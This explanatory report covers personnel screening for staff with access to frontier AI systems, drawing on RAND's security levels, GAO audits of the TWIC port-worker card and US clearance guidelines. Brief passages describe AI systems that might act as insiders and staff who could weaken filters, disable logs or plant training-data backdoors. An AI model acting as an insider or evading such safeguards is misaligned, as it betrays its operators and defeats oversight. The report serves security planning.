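# Personnel screening and credentialing for staff with access to frontier AI systems

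## What is personnel screening, and what would it protect at an AI company?

Personnel screening, or vetting, means checking a person's identity, record and circumstances before giving them access to something valuable or dangerous, and checking again while they have that access. Governments require it for people who work in ports or nuclear power plants, or with state secrets. Security researchers now argue that companies building frontier AI systems (the most capable models of their time) need a version of it for their staff, some of whom have access to files that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to steal from outside.

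Personnel screening is meant to stop insiders, people who have legitimate access and misuse it by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The paper is mainly about AI systems that might themselves act as insiders, but its concepts come from decades of practice with people, and Paul Martin is a former head of the British government's protective security agency. The word "betrays" fits a spy better than a tired engineer who plugs in a stray USB stick, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. A background check can reveal a false CV or heavy debt, but it probably reveals much less about carelessness.

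### Screening, credentials, clearances and access controls

Screening produces a judgement about a person, and a credential is a card or digital token showing that its holder has passed. A well-known American example is the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a biometric card for unescorted access to secure areas of ports and vessels. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for classified information. Technical access controls are the locks, permissions and approval rules that determine who can open a particular file and when.

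The US government makes several of these judgements separately. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a primer on federal practice, describes a suitability or fitness decision on whether a person can do the job honestly, a credentialing decision on whether they may enter buildings and use computer systems, and a national security decision, which covers clearances and some sensitive posts that involve no classified material. Most positions require more than one of these decisions to be favourable.

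A security clearance does not by itself give anyone access to classified data. Federal agencies try to limit how many people see that data, so some cleared employees see none of it until their agency decides that their duties require it. An AI company could do the same, so a researcher might pass its deepest check and still have an account that cannot read the model files. Access controls also depend on screening, because they let in anyone on the access list, including a spy.

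Access controls can partly make up for weak screening. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for companies that want the highest of RAND's five levels of protection. It cites the limits of private vetting as one reason to require dual authorisation, which means two approved people must both consent before a sensitive command runs. Two people can defeat this rule by colluding, so the US government standard on which the draft is based suggests rotating the duty among staff.

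### The six steps

Federal agencies start screening by rating each position by the harm its holder could do, both to public trust (low, moderate or high risk) and to national security (on a scale that runs up to "inestimable" damage). The rating determines how deep the investigation goes. Agencies are now reducing five tiers of investigation to three, partly so that vetted workers can move between agencies more easily. Thiergart and colleagues also tie the depth of screening to the position, using five tiers.

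After that, a complete programme takes each person through six steps:

1. Enrolment. The applicant supplies personal data and usually fingerprints, and the programme establishes that the applicant is the person he or she claims to be (identity proofing).
2. Checks. Investigators or automated systems compare the applicant's account with official and private records. For sensitive posts they may also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant well.
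3. Adjudication. Someone decides, on the results, whether to grant access. In the federal system this is a trained adjudicator who stands outside the investigation. An agency may let the person start on a preliminary decision, which amounts to provisional access.
4. Redress. A person whom the programme refuses can appeal, claiming that the refusal rests on wrong facts or a wrong reading of the rules, or can ask for a waiver, which concedes the facts and argues that he or she is no threat.
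5. Rechecking. The programme looks for new information after it has granted access, increasingly through automated record checks, or continuous vetting.
6. Withdrawal. The programme suspends or revokes access, and somebody then has to disable the card and the accounts.

*Personnel Vetting Basics* describes enrolment, checks, adjudication and continuous vetting. It leaves out redress and withdrawal, which is understandable in a primer, but a programme needs redress to correct wrong refusals and withdrawal to act when a recheck finds a problem.

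### What staff at an AI company can reach

Model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, get the most attention of any asset. RAND concentrated on them because they contain the result of the expensive computing power, data and algorithmic work that go into a model. It cited training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights, and computers to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Those models have long since been overtaken, but the figures show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to make one. The thief can also run the copy without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

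Relatively few jobs need direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues name training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). RAND adds that most of this work can be done without being able to read out the whole file, so a company can route it through a software interface that resists copying. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how few people should have authorised access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

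Training code and methods are harder to protect. An architecture is simple enough for an engineer to remember, and RAND notes that many more people need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently. A rival who learns the methods must still pay for computing power, so the harm comes more slowly, but it extends to the models the rival builds afterwards. In one such case, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a file of several terabytes but can't stop a person from leaving with what they remember, so the case for screening is arguably stronger for methods than for weights.

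Screening could also help protect unreleased models. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from companies' internal research with them, more than from sales to customers. Evaluators, research staff and internal users can work with a model before its public release, and one of them could use it for private ends or help an outsider steal it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore counts thorough vetting, few flagged individuals and strong deterrence as evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a risk is acceptably low.

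Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Safety engineers and data teams maintain them, and anyone dishonest among them could weaken a filter or switch off a log. Someone who can alter training data could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list the inputs to a model among the critical assets. Poorly paid gig workers can also have this access. Martin and Mercer observe that many companies give them fine-tuning work while knowing very little about their values.

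The last category covers the systems that grant access: account directories, badge readers and the cryptographic keys that protect everything else. An administrator of these systems may not work with models at all and still be able to give himself or an accomplice access to one. The category also includes cleaners, electricians and maintenance contractors, because physical access to a machine often gives access to its contents. RAND describes attackers who posed as night cleaners at a London bank and fitted its computers with keystroke recorders.

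Job titles understate what employees can access. Employees tend to collect permissions as they move between roles because nobody cancels the old ones, and Martin and Mercer add that insiders typically gain access beyond what their role allows. A company that screens by position therefore has to know what each person can access.

### RAND's security levels, and why a state recruits staff

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 specialists, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a system could probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts by professionals. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 stops most standard operations by leading intelligence services, and SL5 stops most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.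 The levels account for insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to any company that stops at SL2. The levels are based on expert opinion, not measurement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top of the scale ranged from the view that SL3 measures are enough against anyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable attackers.

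RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, estimate in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 needs at least five years and government help. Thiergart and colleagues want the option of SL5 to exist by 2028 or 2029, sooner than this estimate allows. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and lists personnel security among its main needs, alongside hardware and software.

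Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker at this level has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their proposed defenses include keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. This makes employees more attractive targets, because they already have access and know the security routine. RAND points out that strength against one kind of attack does not compensate for weakness against another, so a company that spends heavily on encryption and little on personnel security gives attackers a reason to target its staff.

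Recruiting insiders is also easier than outsiders tend to think. An intelligence officer does not have to reveal that he works for a government. RAND describes how a recruiter can fit the story to the target: an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast hears of a scheme to slow it down, and one who thinks the company is too secretive hears of a scheme to expose it. This disguise makes the approach more likely to succeed and protects the recruiter if the employee reports it. Once the employee has done a small favour, the recruiter can use it for blackmail. States can also threaten employees' relatives, or train candidates before they apply. Many employers use similar selection criteria, so an agent trained to apply to one company needs little extra preparation to apply to another. North Korean operatives have already obtained remote IT jobs at US companies under stolen identities.

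A check at hiring may miss many insiders because, according to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became active after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. Known cases are a skewed sample, though, since the most skilled infiltrators may never be discovered. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk and that foreign agents in particular are difficult to catch.

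### Martin's model of personnel security

Martin treats screening as one part of a larger system. His model, as he and Mercer present it, sorts protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures come before the decision to trust someone and include checks of identity, criminal records and work history. In-trust measures, which apply once the person has access, are monitoring, confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, and support for staff (which practitioners call aftercare). Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support the other two groups.

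Enrolment, checks and adjudication belong to the pre-trust group, and rechecking and withdrawal to the in-trust group. Redress is harder to place but fits best under governance. If most insiders become threats after they join, a programme that spends nearly all its budget before their first day of work is misallocating it.

Martin and Mercer also describe personnel security as an arms race, because insider risk comes from intelligent people who adapt to the defence. Suppose a programme bars applicants with certain convictions or undeclared foreign ties. That rule may hinder a criminal gang, but a state can look for a recruit who has neither, or approach someone who has already passed screening. Fixed criteria therefore lose some of their value against the attackers who matter most at SL5, and a company has to keep revising what it looks for. It will have little evidence to guide those revisions,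 since Martin and Mercer, who favour personnel security, admit that many of its established practices have limited empirical support.

Existing programmes divide the work between government and employer in different ways:

| Programme | Whom it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| TWIC | Workers who need unescorted access to secure areas of US ports and vessels | The Transportation Security Administration, a federal agency |
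| US security clearance | Military personnel, civil servants and contractors who may need classified information | A government adjudicator outside the investigation |
| Nuclear plant access | Workers who need unescorted access to US nuclear power plants | The plant's operator, under federal rules |
| Draft SL5 standard | Every position at an AI company that adopts it | The company |

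## How do large programmes enrol people, and why do queues form?

The port workers' card, which about 2.3 million people held in December 2025, is the easiest programme in the table above to study from outside. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, has published audits of it since 2004, most recently *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). The audits record how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enrolled more than a million people in eighteen months and what it failed to check while doing so.

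### From application to card

New applicants can pre-enrol online by entering their name, address and other personal details and booking an appointment. TSA expects about 64 percent to do so. All new applicants must visit an enrolment centre, where a government-authorised "trusted agent" from TSA's enrolment contractor scans their identity and immigration documents and takes fingerprints, a photograph and iris scans. Applicants must also disclose any criminal convictions and any official finding of mental incapacity. The enrolment station sends the record to TSA and deletes its own copy. TSA's *Information Collection Supporting Statement* estimates that a new enrolment takes about 55 minutes.

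The applicant pays a $124 fee, which is not refunded if the application is refused. The fee includes $29 for collecting the information and issuing the card, $10 for an FBI criminal records check, and $85 for TSA's assessment and the production of the card. Between 2019 and 2023 these fees recovered an average of 99 percent of TSA's costs. A programme funded this way can afford more staff when applications rise, but it needs those staff in place before the applicants and their fees arrive.

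TSA then runs its checks and, if it finds nothing disqualifying, has the card printed. The card carries a photograph and a chip with two fingerprint templates, and it is valid for five years. Most people (94 percent) have it mailed to them. According to TSA's *TWIC® FAQs*, an applicant with nothing disqualifying on record generally has the card in 7 to 10 business days. However, TSA's stated goal is to respond within 60 days, and it suggests applying at least 60 days before the card is needed. The figures differ because computers can clear simple cases, while a person has to review a possible conviction or an immigration question.

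The contractor operates about 530 enrolment centres. TSA tracks its work with 25 performance measures, weekly and monthly reports, and site visits. The contractor also inspects itself for faults such as outdated signs, broken equipment and staff who are slow to greet applicants. In a recent survey, about 80 percent of respondents were satisfied, but only about 3 percent of the applicants surveyed replied.

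These measures reward speed and good service. TSA also tracks an "invalid enrollment rate", which covers typing errors and unacceptable or mismatched documents. But that rate can only include mistakes that somebody notices, so a forged driving licence that fools the agent counts as a successful enrolment.

### The rollout of 2007 to 2009

Congress ordered a biometric card for port workers in 2002. TSA issued the rule in January 2007, GAO reported a $70 million enrolment contract that April, and the first workers enrolled in October.

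TSA badly underestimated how many port workers would need to enrol. In January 2007 it expected 770,000, GAO reported in 2008, though TSA's later account puts the final planning estimate at 850,000. By September 2008 the estimate had risen to 1.2 million, and 59 percent of those people had yet to enrol, seven months before the deadline. TSA has since carried out more than 8.1 million enrolments, including repeats. It says the number was hard to forecast because the workforce keeps changing. That explanation is fair, because port workers include truck drivers who may visit a terminal twice a year, and nobody had a list of them.

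To stagger enrolment, TSA and the Coast Guard divided the country into 42 regions and gave each a deadline on or before the national deadline of 15 April 2009. The contractor added enrolment stations, sent out mobile centres, extended its hours and opened a site solely to activate cards for the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2009) found that 1,121,461 workers had enrolled by the national deadline, over 93 percent of the expected total, and that there had been no major disruption at ports.

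Enrolment went less smoothly locally. Baltimore's port set itself an early deadline and told TSA about it several times, but so many people turned up that they exceeded the centre's capacity and the fire marshal came. The contractor opened a second centre in a nearby hotel the same day. In New York, the wait for a card rose from 6 days to 6–9 weeks as the regional deadline approached. In Brownsville, Texas, many applicants were Mexican citizens with no email address and a Mexican mobile number, so nobody managed to tell them that their cards had arrived.

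TSA expected some workers to reach the deadline without a card, so it set up an online database where a port could confirm that a worker had enrolled and then grant interim access. New York users had trouble reaching the records. Even when such a system works, it lets people in because they have applied, so when the queue is long, people whose checks are unfinished have access for weeks rather than briefly. An AI company that lets new researchers start on provisional access would have the same problem whenever its checks fell behind.

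### What documents and fingerprints prove

Identity proofing has to establish that the claimed person exists, that the documents are genuine, and that the applicant is the person the documents describe. Establishing one of these does not establish the others. A forger can put a real person's details on a fake licence. An impostor can also use a false birth certificate to get a genuine licence from a careless office, and inspecting the licence will not reveal the fraud.

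A fingerprint identifies someone only if there is an earlier print to compare it with. The FBI search in the TWIC process looks for the applicant's prints in criminal records. GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2011) calls this a negative identification check. A search with no match shows that the applicant's prints aren't in those records, but it doesn't show who the applicant is. Someone who has never been arrested in the United States can enrol as John Smith and get the same clean result as the real John Smith.

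The fingerprint search is still worth its $10 because it catches people with criminal records who apply under new names. TSA also uses the data it collects to stop one person from getting two cards under different names. After that, the prints tie the cardholder to the identity he or she claimed at enrolment, whether or not that claim was true.

To test the process, GAO's investigators went to one or more enrolment centres with counterfeit or fraudulently obtained documents and claimed to be US-born citizens. They gave fingerprints, had their photographs taken and otherwise followed the procedure. TSA checked their backgrounds and issued them genuine cards. Investigators then got into several ports using these cards, counterfeit cards and false reasons for their visits. GAO withheld the locations at TSA's request and cautions that the results cannot be generalised to all centres and ports.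 However, the ports it tested handled 54 percent of US container trade in 2009, and every enrolment centre follows the same procedure.

Most of the weaknesses GAO found were in the connections between steps. Each centre had a device that scored how likely an identity document was to be authentic, but the automated background check did not use the score. From April 2010 TSA forwarded the agents' comments to the system that collects its threat data, but GAO thought this did not correct the weakness, partly because a scanned document loses the holograms and colour-shifting ink that would expose a fake. By December 2010 TSA had approved about half of all cards after the automated check alone, so in those cases the agent at the counter was the last person who could have stopped an impostor.

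US-born applicants did not have to prove their citizenship. They could show either a passport or documents that did not state their nationality. Nearly 86 percent of approved enrolments came from people who described themselves as US-born. Applicants also did not have to name an employer or a port, although the regulations called for both where they were known. TSA said that many applicants had no employer yet, because employers wanted to see the card first, and that confirming the information would cost too much. GAO found no documents to support TSA's claims about cost. TSA had not assessed the programme's internal controls before launch, and officials said they had focused its design on getting cards to workers.

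A low count of detected impostors is weak evidence that a programme has few of them. By September 2010, after about 1,676,000 enrolments, TSA's background checks had identified 18 cases of possible fraud, or roughly one in 93,000. All 18 applicants had said they were born abroad, a group on which TSA ran extra identity checks. TSA found no cases among the much larger group who claimed US birth, but fraud is unlikely to have occurred only among the people it checked more closely. GAO searched court records and Coast Guard reports and found five cases in which people without legal status had fraudulently obtained or tried to obtain a card. Immigration officers were involved in four of those cases.

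A stolen identity, like those the North Korean IT workers used, is harder to detect than an invented one. A records search confirms that the person exists and may find a clean history, but that history belongs to somebody else, so searching it more thoroughly doesn't help. The employer has to compare the applicant's face or fingerprints with something the true owner gave a trustworthy office earlier, such as a passport photograph. TSA says it intends to check identity and citizenship against State Department passport data, which would make this kind of comparison possible for people who have passports.

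Verifying an applicant's identity is harder remotely than in person, and TSA has been cautious about trying it. Since May 2025 the FBI has allowed agencies to reuse an applicant's fingerprints for a second credential if they first verify biometrically that the same person is applying. Remote verification could therefore spare some truck drivers a second trip to be fingerprinted, but as of December 2025 TSA had no method for it and no plans to explore one. Officials told GAO that the change might require a new rule and new fees, and that few applicants would benefit.

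TSA allows online renewal, and 86 percent of cardholders who have renewed since it began keeping count did so that way. They must have enrolled in person for their current card, and they can renew online only once in ten years because the photograph goes out of date. An impostor who gets past an enrolment agent once can therefore hold a card for about a decade before having to see an agent again. TSA keeps checking the fingerprints against criminal records during that time, but because the prints are the impostor's own, the checks will reveal a later arrest but not the false identity.

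TSA says it is reviewing its procedures to be surer of applicants' identities. Large programmes have some excuse for accepting weaker proof. TSA expects about 290,000 new enrolments a year, so an extra half-hour of checking for each would take 145,000 hours, the work of roughly 80 full-time staff. An AI company that hires 1,000 people a year has far less reason to accept weak proof, since the same half-hour would add only 500 hours. The company can also require every recruit to appear in person with a passport before getting access to anything sensitive, and it knows what job the recruit is supposed to do.

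### The arithmetic of a queue

A backlog grows whenever more cases arrive than the programme closes. If *A* is the number of cases that arrive each week, *C* the number closed each week and *B* the backlog, next week's backlog is *B* + *A* − *C*. Once *C* exceeds *A*, the backlog takes *B* / (*C* − *A*) weeks to clear. If the programme handles cases in the order they arrive, someone who joins the queue waits about *B* / *C* weeks.

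GAO's 2009 audit contains enough data to try this on the TWIC rollout. The last column below is the difference between the two before it, and serves as a rough measure of the backlog:

| Date | Enrolled so far | Cards activated so far | Enrolled, no active card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2008 | 527,820 | 347,876 | 179,944 |
| 21 November 2008 | 674,963 | 432,325 | 242,638 |
| 26 March 2009 | 1,058,250 | 836,621 | 221,629 |
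| 30 April 2009 | 1,158,770 | 957,501 | 201,269 |
| 25 June 2009 | 1,256,050 | 1,096,860 | 159,190 |
| 23 July 2009 | 1,288,630 | 1,142,460 | 146,170 |

In the eight weeks after 26 September 2008, about 18,400 people enrolled each week and about 10,600 activated a card, so the backlog grew by nearly 63,000. Over the next four months, TSA and its contractor more than doubled their pace, to about 22,600 activations a week. But enrolments also rose, to about 21,500 a week, because deadlines were approaching, so the backlog shrank by only about 1,200 a week. At that rate, it would have taken about three and a half years to clear.

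After the national deadline, enrolments fell to about 10,800 a week between 30 April and 23 July 2009. Activations also fell, to about 15,400 a week, but the backlog still shrank almost four times as fast as it had in the winter. It did not return to its September level until June. Eight weeks of growth had taken about seven months to reverse, because the backlog depends on the gap between *A* and *C*, and a programme already working at full capacity can rarely widen that gap much in its favour.

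Dividing the late March backlog of 221,629 by 22,600 activations a week gives an estimated wait of just under ten weeks between enrolling and holding a working card. On the day of the national deadline, 214,505 enrolled workers had no active card, but 129,090 of them had a card ready to collect. If the same proportion held in March, TSA and the card printers accounted for about four weeks of the wait, and collection accounted for the other six. The estimate is rough because the count also includes people whom TSA had refused or who had given up, but it suggests that faster background checks would have fixed only part of the delay. TSA now mails cards to nearly everyone, which removes the collection step where most of the backlog was waiting.

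Queues also form when capacity looks sufficient on average, because applications come in bunches and staff time left unused on a quiet day cannot be used on a busy one. For a single desk with random arrivals and random handling times, the standard formula gives an average time from arrival to decision of 1 / (*C* − *A*) days, where *C* is the number of cases the desk can close per day and *A* is the number it receives. A desk that can close 10 cases a day and receives 9 will take one day on average. If it receives 9.9, the average is ten days. If a manager sees that staff are busy 90 percent of the time and cuts the "spare" tenth, waiting times will rise by far more than a tenth.

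The same arithmetic applies to a company that starts screening late. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees whom it has never screened properly, hires 50 more a month, and builds a team that can complete 100 screenings a month. New hires take up half of that capacity, which leaves 50 screenings a month for existing staff, so screening them all takes 60 months. If the company also repeats each screening after five years, that eventually adds another 50 cases a month, and the team has no spare capacity left. The company would have to hire temporary investigators for the first year or two, or first screen the few hundred people who can access the model weights.

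TSA expects new TWIC enrolments to stay level from 2025 to 2027 while renewals rise from about 277,000 to 379,000 a year. The cards expire after five years, so each surge of applicants later returns to the queue, although a ten-minute online renewal takes much less work than a first enrolment.

### One data centre and three contractors

Part of the autumn 2008 backlog came from a power failure on 21 October at the government data centre in Annapolis Junction, Maryland. It damaged a component of the enrolment and activation system, and nobody had a spare. GAO reports that activations stopped until late November, but its figures show about 27,000 more activations over three of those weeks, so either the stoppage was incomplete or some earlier activations were counted late. TSA postponed several regional deadlines.

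The failure also left TSA unable to reset the PINs on 410,000 cards already issued, so any of those workers who forgot a PIN needed a new card. GAO calculated that replacing all 410,000 could cost government and industry up to about $26 million. By August 2009 only 1,246 people had asked for a replacement, at a total cost of roughly $79,000. TSA expected to have a disaster recovery plan by the next year and a system to support it by 2012, nearly four years after the failure. Centralising the records had made the programme easier to run, but it also meant that one broken part in Maryland could delay a worker in Texas. Before a screening programme makes anyone's job depend on a card, it needs a second site and a tested way to keep working while the first is down.

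The other failure developed more slowly and involved the staff who decide difficult cases. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2011) examined the centre where TSA reviews applicants whose automated checks turn up something adverse. Its 53 staff handled about 36,000 cases a month, covering port workers, airport workers and drivers of hazardous cargo. Even if they had all worked only on files, each would have had to finish about 32 a day, or one every fifteen minutes. Incomplete criminal records slowed some of these reviews.

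Of the 53, 38 worked for a contractor. TSA had chosen contractors because it considered them the most readily available workforce. It had used three firms since 2005 because it had to put each contract out to bid again when it ended, and a backlog followed every change of contractor. New adjudicators took 8 to 10 months to become proficient, and the federal staff who had to train them also had their own cases to decide.

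A rough calculation shows how large a backlog a change of contractor could cause. Suppose that the centre can just keep up with its 36,000 cases a month, that contractors do work in proportion to their numbers, and that a new team works at half speed for nine months. The centre then falls behind by about 13,000 cases a month and builds a backlog of about 116,000. If it then works 10 percent faster than cases arrive, it needs 32 months to catch up, by which time the next contractor may be about to start. The real backlogs were probably smaller, because the federal staff regularly worked overtime for five years. Staffing limits still left the centre unable to do its quality checks or send timely letters telling applicants of a possible refusal.

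Only two federal adjudicators had left since the centre opened. GAO recommended that TSA draw up a staffing plan that weighed the costs and benefits of contractors, and TSA's parent department agreed. Contractors make sense for a temporary surge at the enrolment counter, where a new agent can follow a script. Adjudication takes most of a year to learn, so an employer deciding whether to outsource it should take into account the backlog at each change of contract.

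## What do background checks look at, and how is the decision made?

Screening programmes decide in two main ways. The US Transportation Security Administration checks each port worker's record against a list of disqualifying factors and issues the card to anyone who has none of them. Adjudicators of US security clearances consider the applicant's whole life and grant eligibility only if they have no remaining doubts. The two methods reject different people, so an AI company has to choose between them or combine them.

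### The list of bars for port workers

The TWIC rules (49 CFR part 1572) also cover truck drivers who carry hazardous materials. For these drivers, Congress had required only a background check to make sure they posed no security risk. According to the National Employment Law Project's *A Summary of the New Federal Security Standards Regulating Transportation Workers* (2015), TSA turned this general standard into a list of 35 offences.

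A conviction for some offences on the port workers' list permanently disqualifies an applicant. In TSA's *Disqualifying criminal offenses* (2011), these offences include espionage, treason, terrorism, murder, bomb threats and the unlawful possession of explosives. Only felonies count, and a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity has the same effect as a conviction.

Other felonies, including fraud, bribery, smuggling, robbery, arson, extortion, firearms offences and drug dealing, disqualify an applicant only for a limited time. TSA rejects anyone who was convicted of one of these crimes less than seven years ago or left prison for it less than five years ago. Someone convicted in 2015 and released in 2023 therefore has to wait until 2028, although the seven years ended in 2022. Welfare fraud and passing bad cheques don't count as fraud, and simple drug possession is not on the list.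 The offences and periods were unchanged in December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Disqualifying criminal offenses*.

Applicants must also be US nationals, permanent residents, refugees or asylum holders, or have one of the visas named in the rules. These include the H-1B, L-1 and O-1, which AI companies commonly use to hire foreign researchers. For most of these categories, nationality makes no difference, so a citizen of a rival state who works lawfully in the United States is checked against the same list of disqualifying crimes as a US citizen.

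TSA also searches terrorist watchlists, Interpol data and other databases. According to TSA's *Disqualifying Offenses Factors*, its adjudicators have some discretion to refuse an applicant with extensive convictions or a conviction for a serious crime that is not on the list. The regulations also let them refuse anyone who has spent more than 365 consecutive days in prison. Involuntary commitment to a mental health facility or a formal finding of mental incapacity also disqualifies an applicant, but voluntary treatment does not.

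None of the listed disqualifications concerns debt, foreign relatives or travel. Espionage disqualifies an applicant only if it led to a conviction, and convicted spies are unlikely to apply for a port card. The watchlists might catch an agent whom some government already suspects. A list of disqualifications could cover more than crime. When hiring its own staff, TSA rejects applicants who have an unpaid tax lien of any amount or who owe child support and are not paying it off.

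### Which criminal records TSA can see

How well a list of disqualifying crimes works depends on the quality of the records used to check people against it. Between July 2010 and June 2011, automated checks flagged about 397,000 (42 percent) of the 938,000 people who enrolled in TSA's programmes for port workers, airport workers and hazardous materials drivers. An adjudicator had to review each flagged person, but GAO found in 2011 that adjudicators often lacked information they needed.

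The main obstacle was legal, because the FBI lets police forces and other criminal justice agencies see records from every state but classed TSA as a "noncriminal justice" user. TSA described this as the access a private company gets when it checks a new recruit, so an AI company would probably not see more than TSA did. TSA received federal records, plus fuller state records from 15 states. For the other states, it often could not see the outcome of a charge, the sentence or the prison release date, which the five-year bar depends on.

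The FBI's own files had gaps too. The Department of Justice reported in 2006 that about half of the records in the FBI's national index lacked a final outcome. Under TSA's rules, if a check shows an arrest for a listed crime but no outcome, the applicant has 60 days to prove in writing that the arrest did not lead to a conviction. Otherwise, TSA refuses the card. By November 2010, TSA had sent 62,000 notices that an applicant might be disqualified, and in about 38 percent of those cases the record had no outcome. TSA believed that wider access to criminal records would have settled many of these cases.

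Missing records can also allow an applicant with a conviction to get a card, because state files contain some convictions that are absent from the FBI's index. TSA and the FBI had not determined how large this risk was, and GAO recommended that they do so together.

TSA argued that it deserved police-level access because its checks are meant to prevent attacks. The FBI replied that a 1998 law on sharing criminal records classes licensing decisions, and even national security clearances, as noncriminal. The FBI had the better argument, because issuing a port card is much like issuing a licence. But TSA also didn't use some of the information it already had. Florida, Texas and Maryland ran their own checks on hazardous materials drivers and sent TSA the results. TSA's case system could take in only Florida's, and TSA said reading the rest separately would delay a caseload of more than 12,000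 drivers a month.

The FBI planned a system for 2014 that would give agencies such as TSA more information from 36 states. An FBI study estimated that the system might add information for roughly 15 percent of TSA's applicants.

A larger change began in February 2026, when an executive order directed the attorney general to give TSA's parent department as much access to criminal records as the law permits. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* describes an October 2026 memorandum in which TSA's administrator said the agency was moving to "Purpose Code S", the label the FBI uses for national security background inquiries. TSA expects to get fuller records faster under this code, but it has not explained what extra information it will get or how widely it will use the code. The underlying law requires each person's written consent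 and restricts what an agency may do with the records.

Wider access does not help if TSA searches for the wrong person. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general compared the records of 457 airport workers with TSA's records and found inconsistencies in identifying information. The inspector general warned that such errors could lead TSA to assess someone else or miss adverse information about the applicant.

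### Clearances and the whole person

TSA approves a port worker unless it finds a reason to refuse, but adjudicators of US security clearances start from the opposite presumption. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, allow them to approve an applicant only when this is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant can fail because the adjudicator is unsure.

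Most of the evidence comes from the applicant. The Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which is replacing the older SF-86, covers places lived, jobs, foreign travel and close associates. Some intelligence and law enforcement posts require a psychological evaluation or a polygraph in addition to the usual record checks and interviews. DCSA is the Defense Department agency that runs most federal background investigations. Its *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires cleared contractors' staff to submit an updated form every five years, whatever their clearance level.

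The form also tests applicants' honesty. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact is a security concern in itself, and refusing to answer normally leads to an unfavourable decision. Hiding an embarrassing debt may hurt an applicant's case more than the debt would have. However, the test only works for lies that an investigator can detect.

An adjudicator then goes through 13 guidelines. Each explains why a subject matters, lists facts that could raise a concern and lists facts that could mitigate it. The table gives one example of each:

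| Guideline | Possible concern | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage or terrorism against the country | The applicant did not know the group's unlawful aims and left on learning them |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a government could apply pressure | Ties in the United States so deep that the applicant would put its interests first |
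| C. Foreign preference | An undeclared foreign passport | Second citizenship that comes only from the applicant's parents |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the applicant to blackmail | The conduct can no longer serve as a basis for coercion |
| E. Personal conduct | A deliberate omission from a security form | A prompt correction before anyone confronts the applicant |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Job loss or illness caused the debts, and the applicant acted responsibly |
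| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving | Completed treatment and aftercare |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use while holding a clearance | A pattern of abstinence |
| I. Psychological conditions | A professional's opinion that a condition may impair judgement | The applicant keeps to a treatment that controls it |
| J. Criminal conduct | Credible evidence of a crime, even without a charge | Years without another offence |
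| K. Handling protected information | Storing protected files in an unauthorised place | An inadvertent, promptly reported mistake |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign organisation | The applicant stops on learning of the conflict |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised entry into a computer system | Minor misuse solely to get work done efficiently |

Guidelines K and M would apply to an AI company almost unchanged, because K already covers an employer's proprietary information as well as state secrets.

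When an applicant matches an entry in the middle column, the adjudicator weighs nine further factors before deciding, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the applicant's age and motive at the time, and whether the conduct exposes the applicant to pressure. The Security Executive Agent calls this approach the whole-person concept. Several minor concerns can lead to a refusal if they form a pattern, and so can a single grave one.

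TSA can only issue a card or refuse it, but the adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or approval on condition that the person accepts extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements.

Clearances also have some fixed bars. A 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment prohibits agencies from clearing a current illegal drug user or an addict, and allows no waiver. For the most closely held programmes, the law also bars anyone who was sentenced by a US court to more than a year in prison and served at least a year, unless the agency grants a waiver.

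### Matching the investigation to the job

*Personnel Vetting Basics* describes a new system with three tiers of investigation. The bottom tier covers ordinary low-risk jobs. The middle tier covers Secret clearances and jobs with a moderate risk to public trust. The top tier covers Top Secret clearances and high-risk public trust jobs, including some with no national security role.

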